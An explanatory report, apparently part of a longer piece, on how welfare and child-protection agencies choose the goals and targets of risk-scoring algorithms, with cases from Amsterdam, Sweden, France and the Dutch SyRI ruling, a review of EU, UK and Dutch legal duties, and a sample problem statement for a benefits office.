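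Amnesty International calls the requirement that fraud detection pay for itself a "perverse incentive", but still concentrates on the tool. Its summary makes eight recommendations, including compensation for discrimination, a public register, a ban on nationality in risk scores and binding human rights assessments. None would directly end the requirement, so an authority could follow all eight and still reward its staff for recovering as much money as possible.

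### Warnings in France and Sweden

The critique implies that a warning without a scandal may lead to no repair, and two other welfare systems lend this some support. Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to score parents who claimed money for days off work with a sick child. The government's inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the analysis. In November 2024, six years later, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published evidence that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree.

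The French agency CNAF scores the risk of overpayment for households that receive family benefits, using a model it had never audited for bias. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions of the model, in which a low income, unemployment or an address in a poor area raised a person's score. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

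These organisations want more than the removal of particular variables. People on low incomes often receive benefits that depend on circumstances that change frequently, so overpayments are more common among them. A model designed to detect overpayments will tend to flag poor people, even if income is not one of its inputs. CNAF can reasonably answer that early detection spares a family a large debt later, but that answer would be stronger if the agency looked as hard for underpayments.

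### Testing the critique

Some harms are hard to foresee. Amsterdam took more precautions than most cities, but the bias in Smart Check still reversed during its pilot. No review of the city's goal would have predicted which group the new errors would affect, so agencies will always need some way to correct a system after launch. The Dutch tax authority and the Australian department cannot claim that their harms were hard to foresee, because their officials had warnings in writing years before they acted.

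A late repair can still be substantial. The Dutch move to proportionate repayment came after the damage, but it changed the rule that had ruined families. The hospital software's new target also followed published criticism. An agency can respond to a scandal by changing its target, its penalties or its measure of success, and the critique is strongest when a repair changes none of them.

Quick, limited fixes also have a practical advantage. Suspending a penalty or removing an unlawful indicator helps at once, whereas a debate about the purpose of a benefits system can take years, and a family whose payments have stopped cannot wait that long. Pressure for reform may fade once press coverage ends, so a minister who announces a quick fix could also set a date for deciding what the system is for.

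Finally, withdrawing a model may return decisions to staff who are biased themselves, as it did in Amsterdam. In the childcare benefits affair, staff using an ordinary database search put more than 6,000 applicants with Ghanaian nationality under suspicion, which a ban on risk models would not have prevented. The agency can still withdraw a bad model and change the manual process too. It would need to keep counting, for each group, how many people staff investigate, how much money they demand back, and how many of those demands fail on appeal.

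## Reviewing the goal before a system is built

Fixing a system after a scandal comes too late for the people it has already harmed. An agency can instead review its goal and target variable before building the system, when it has little to lose by changing them. In such a review, staff check whether they can answer their question with the data they have, list the harms the system could cause, and consult the people it would affect. The effect of the review depends largely on whether anyone outside the project can change or stop it.

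### The oracle question

Coston and Kawakami sketch a series of questions for the first of these tasks. They put validity before fairness, because equal error rates mean little if the model predicts the wrong thing. They also distrust checklists, because a team that asks whether it has done everything necessary before release has already assumed it will release something. Their questions start with whether a model is appropriate at all, and call for written answers instead of a yes or no.

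A team first describes the decision staff have to make and what would count as success. It then writes down the question it would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. In child protection, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Next, the team lists the outcomes in its records and asks for which families each outcome would differ from the oracle's answer.

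| Recorded outcome | Families for whom it exists | Where it may differ from the oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another report within six months | All reported families | People report poor families and families of colour more readily, whatever the true risk |
| Removal from home within two years | Only families the agency has investigated | Harm in other families never appears |

Evidence can support even an imperfect proxy. Coston and Kawakami cite a study from Allegheny County in which children with a high predicted risk of removal were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. That supports removal as a proxy for harm on average, although the proxy could work better for some groups than for others.

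The team also explains why each input should be related to the oracle's answer, and compares the people in the training data with the people the model will score. In the worked example, the records run from 2015 to 2020, but a new rule in mid-2019 required teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. About three quarters of the data therefore predate the rule, which changed who gets reported. Finally, the team writes down what it expects the model to add to the information staff already have.

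Coston and Kawakami had not tried the questions on working teams, and they do not think good answers are enough to justify a model. They suggest having an independent board review the answers, much as ethics boards review research on people. The questions are better at exposing a bad target than a bad goal. For example, a benefits office that only wants to spend less could answer most of them honestly and well.

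### What an impact assessment leaves out

An impact assessment is a report on the likely effects of a project, and governments have long required them for roads and pipelines. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is a proxy for harm. An environmental assessment measures the pollutants in a river, not the illness of someone who drinks from it. Assessors of an algorithm can easily measure a difference in error rates between groups, but not a claimant's fear of opening a letter. The assessment covers only the impacts that assessors have agreed to define.

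In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The firm followed international guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security and free expression but, according to Metcalf and colleagues, its report did not mention the refugee crisis.

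Adding impacts to an assessment's list helps, but nobody can know when the list is complete, because the only way to check one assessment is to do another. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, add that an assessment before launch must rely on existing information, such as earlier uses of similar systems. It is therefore likely to miss new harms.

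Someone also has to judge the assessment. Under American rules on privacy assessments, agencies assess their own projects and decide whether the result is adequate. An organisation in that position can gradually define compliance as whatever it already does. Canada requires federal agencies to complete a scored questionnaire, which covers matters such as whether the stakes are very high and whether the effects are reversible. The total score determines the level of risk. Critics object that an agency can complete the questionnaire without explaining how the system works. An agency can also admit that the stakes are very high and still keep the same goal.

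*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a stronger version, in which developers would submit their assessment to a government agency. The agency would require public consultation, order changes and publish parts of the documents. This would end self-assessment, but Metcalf and colleagues warn that a regulator cannot list the harms alone, because it knows too little about the lives of the people affected.

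### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Amsterdam asked its Participation Council about Smart Check, the city's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The council advised the city on work and welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Several official bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center.

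City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design began. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s. Two more meetings did not persuade the members. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop, for reasons that Openresearch.amsterdam summarises:

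- The model used facts such as year of birth, and the members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city acted mainly on the first point. It removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was handling personal data responsibly. But it kept the project, and the council withdrew from it.

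The second objection is harder to assess. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the pilot's 1,600 would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application and that the model also looked for honest mistakes. Both are fair points about the use of data, but neither shows that searching for faulty applications was the best use of the money. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person.

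The elected council had no real say either. It learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and IJmker felt members were "being informed" rather than asked.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own platform, credits the Participation Council with a "crucial role" and says the decision to end the project reflected the council's concerns. However, the alderman's reason, that the city could not rule out discrimination, matched only the first of the council's three objections.

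Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right. If people would reject every version of a system, asking them which variables to drop cannot produce agreement, so the city needed to settle the dispute about the goal first.

In January 2024, two months after the alderman's announcement, the city abolished the Participation Council. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the abolition was connected to it.

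The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for a successor council. The new council has 6 to 12 members and can give advice, whether or not the city asks for it, while officials are still preparing a policy or project. The city's executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time, but can decide against it. The executive also appoints the members, and nobody who served on the old council can join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes those who know most about Smart Check.

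### Consultation on design and a say over the goal

When the agency consults people on a system's design, it asks them how to build the system, for example which facts to leave out. People have a say over the goal only if they can also say whether the system should be built, and if their answer can change the outcome. The Participation Council was consulted on the design but gave its view on the goal anyway.

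Amsterdam gave residents more opportunity to question a later project, a vehicle that scans streets with cameras and AI. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a survey of 862 people, a focus group of about 40 and a panel of 15 that deliberately included critics. Members of the focus group asked whether the vehicle should exist, and the project team let them discuss less intrusive options. The changes that followed concerned how long the city keeps the data, what the vehicle looks like, and when and where it scans. ECNL, which helped develop the method the city was testing, reports that participants came to trust the city more. It does not report what would have happened if they had rejected the vehicle.

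The city's own advice, in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, is that officials should tell people from the beginning what they can influence and what the city will do with their input, and should explain decisions that go against it. In an invitation that followed this advice, officials might have told the Participation Council that it could change the variables but not end the project. Its members could then have decided whether three meetings were worth their time.

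Auditors often arrive too late to raise the question at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective "may certify an unequal policy". They want auditors to ask four questions:

1. Who defined the problem, which alternatives did they consider, and what would happen without automation?
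2. Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and can the agency switch the system off?
3. Who gains, and who bears the cost of errors, delays and appeals?
4. Who can contest a decision and get it corrected in time?

The first question would require an agency to name its proxies and explain why they represent its goal. The fourth concerns individual decisions, and winning an appeal against one does not change the goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore add that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before launch. Their opinion article does not say what should happen if a community and an agency disagree. They would add the test to existing assessments, so the content of those assessments matters.

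### What the law requires

**The European Union.** Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The list of high-risk uses includes systems with which authorities judge who is entitled to benefits, or decide to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The body must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often
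- the groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk
- how people will oversee it
- what the body will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain

The body then notifies a national regulator, which does not have to approve the assessment first. It starts from the system's intended purpose, so it can complete every item of the assessment without justifying that purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act only encourages agencies to involve affected groups "where appropriate".

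The rules for developers come closer to addressing the choice of target. Article 10 requires developers to examine their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, and they must explain in their technical documents what the system is designed to optimise. Under such rules, the makers of the American hospital software would have had to write down that they were using cost to choose patients with the greatest need. A benefits office that builds its own model has the developer's duties as well as the user's.

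After launch, a public body must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the regulator. The developer must monitor performance throughout the system's life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. This reporting duty suits sudden failures better than slow harms. If 100 people abandon valid claims, nobody will report an incident unless someone links their decisions to both the system and a breach of the law.

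The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

In the United Kingdom, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This duty applies to everything they do, including the choice of a goal or a model. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. However, a body can go ahead once it has properly considered the effects, and the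 duty does not cover low income, which is not a protected characteristic.

Government policy also requires departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, using a standard form with a field for "alternatives considered". In that field of its record for the Universal Credit advances model, DWP named no alternative and wrote that its other fraud controls are "complementary rather than alternatives". In the field for impact assessments, it gave its own conclusion that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment. DWP published the record in December 2025, more than three years after the model came into regular use.

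The Dutch human rights and algorithms assessment starts with the reasons for using an algorithm and the aims it should serve, so it covers the goal. Interoperable Europe, an EU site about digital public services, describes the assessment as recommended for public authorities, which is weaker than a legal requirement. Amsterdam carried one out for its Smart Check model. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the assessment and the expected advantages, but not the Participation Council's advice to stop. Amsterdam also classes an algorithm against illegal holiday rentals as "impactful" in the register, but leaves the field for an impact assessment empty.

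According to the explanatory notes to Amsterdam's 2025 rules, Dutch welfare law requires municipalities to let people on benefits advise early on policy proposals.

| Duty | Does it reach the goal? | Does it reach the target? |
|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | No, the agency takes the purpose as given | Only through the harms it lists |
| EU duties on developers | No | Yes, they must document their assumptions |
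| EU monitoring and incident reports | No | Only if a bad target causes a reportable harm |
| UK equality duty | Yes, but the agency need only consider the effects | Yes, with the same limit |
| UK algorithm record | It asks for reasons and alternatives | It asks for a description |
| Dutch human rights assessment | Yes, but it is only recommended | Yes, with the same limit |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | It describes the goal | It may describe the target |
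| Dutch welfare law | Yes, through advice the city can reject | Only if the city puts it in a proposal |

### The SyRI ruling

A court can stop a system that these procedures would let through. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records such as work, benefits, tax and housing data to flag people for possible fraud, and the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

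The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between this aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal.

The ruling ended this method of looking for fraud but left agencies free to pursue the same goal in other ways. It also gave legal weight to the kind of proportionality argument that the Participation Council made two years later. A similar case against Smart Check would have been harder to win, because Amsterdam disclosed which kinds of data its model used and tested the model for bias.

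### Cost, delay and self-assessment

Early review takes money and time. Amsterdam set aside €30,000 for participation in the scanning project, about 6% of what it later estimated it had spent on Smart Check. The €30,000 probably does not cover all the staff time. ECNL concedes that the work took months longer than usual and that some people thought it was slowing development without improving the result.

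Delay can also cost money if the model works. At the advances model's rate of savings, a six-month review would have cost DWP about £0.7 million in direct savings. An agency facing an urgent fraud can use a simple temporary check while it reviews the larger plan.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem, because a completed form can make a bad project look respectable. An agency can test for it by counting how many of its past reviews changed a goal or stopped a project. If the last 20 projects all passed with their goals unchanged, the process is probably a formality, unless staff had already dropped their weaker ideas.

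An outside assessor reduces the problem of self-assessment, but a consultant who depends on the agency for the next contract may be reluctant to object. A panel of benefit recipients is more independent, yet few people would give 15 unelected members a veto over public spending. An elected council could reasonably make the decision, provided it sees the panel's written advice while officials can still change the goal. Amsterdam had both a panel and a council but involved the council only when the pilot was about to start.

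None of these proposals comes with evidence that reviewed systems do less harm than unreviewed ones. Wang and colleagues would still put the burden of proof on the agency, and a written review at least records what the agency expected, so others can check later whether it was right.

### A problem statement for the benefits office

The imaginary benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month and can review 100. It might write the following page before building a model. In the test in the last row, the office randomly splits each month's applications into two halves. It reviews 50 applications selected by the model from one half and 50 selected by a published rule from the other. Over six months, each method gets 300 reviews. A difference of 30 wrong payments between the two methods would be larger than chance usually produces.

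| Question | The office's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Staff fully checked 500 applications chosen at random. They found 35 that would have led to an overpayment and 20 that would have led to an underpayment. In 30 of these 55 cases, the applicant had irregular earnings and had misunderstood the question about wages. |
| What can the office do without prediction? | Rewrite the question, move the deadline to after payday and send a reminder. It will do this first, then check another 500 random applications after six months. If it still needs to select cases, it can use a published rule: review applicants who have more than one employer, drawing lots if there are too many. |
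| What would a model predict? | Whether a full check would find the monthly payment wrong by more than £10, in either direction. |
| Whom does this target under-record? | People who never apply, and people who withdraw before a check ends. It may also wrongly count people who cannot find a document, so reviewers will record "not proved" separately from "wrong". |
| What is the objective? | To correct as many wrong payments as possible with 100 reviews a month. An underpayment counts as much as an overpayment, and no team has a savings target. |
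| What happens after a flag? | A reviewer phones the applicant. Payments start on time, and any later repayment covers only the error. |
| Which harms will the office monitor? | Long waits, withdrawals, successful appeals, and rent arrears or new debts after three months. It will compare these by age, sex, disability, nationality and parenthood, and pay for 20 extra checks a month on applications nobody flagged. |
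| Who decides, and who can object? | An elected committee votes on the goal in public after reading advice from a panel of claimants. It must answer each objection in writing. |
| Which result would stop the project? | The office will not build a model if fewer than 30 of the next 500 random applications are wrong. It will abandon the model if, in the six-month test, it finds fewer than 30 more wrong payments than the published rule. It will also stop if the model flags blameless people in any monitored group more than 1.5 times as often as other blameless people, and a second sample confirms the gap. |
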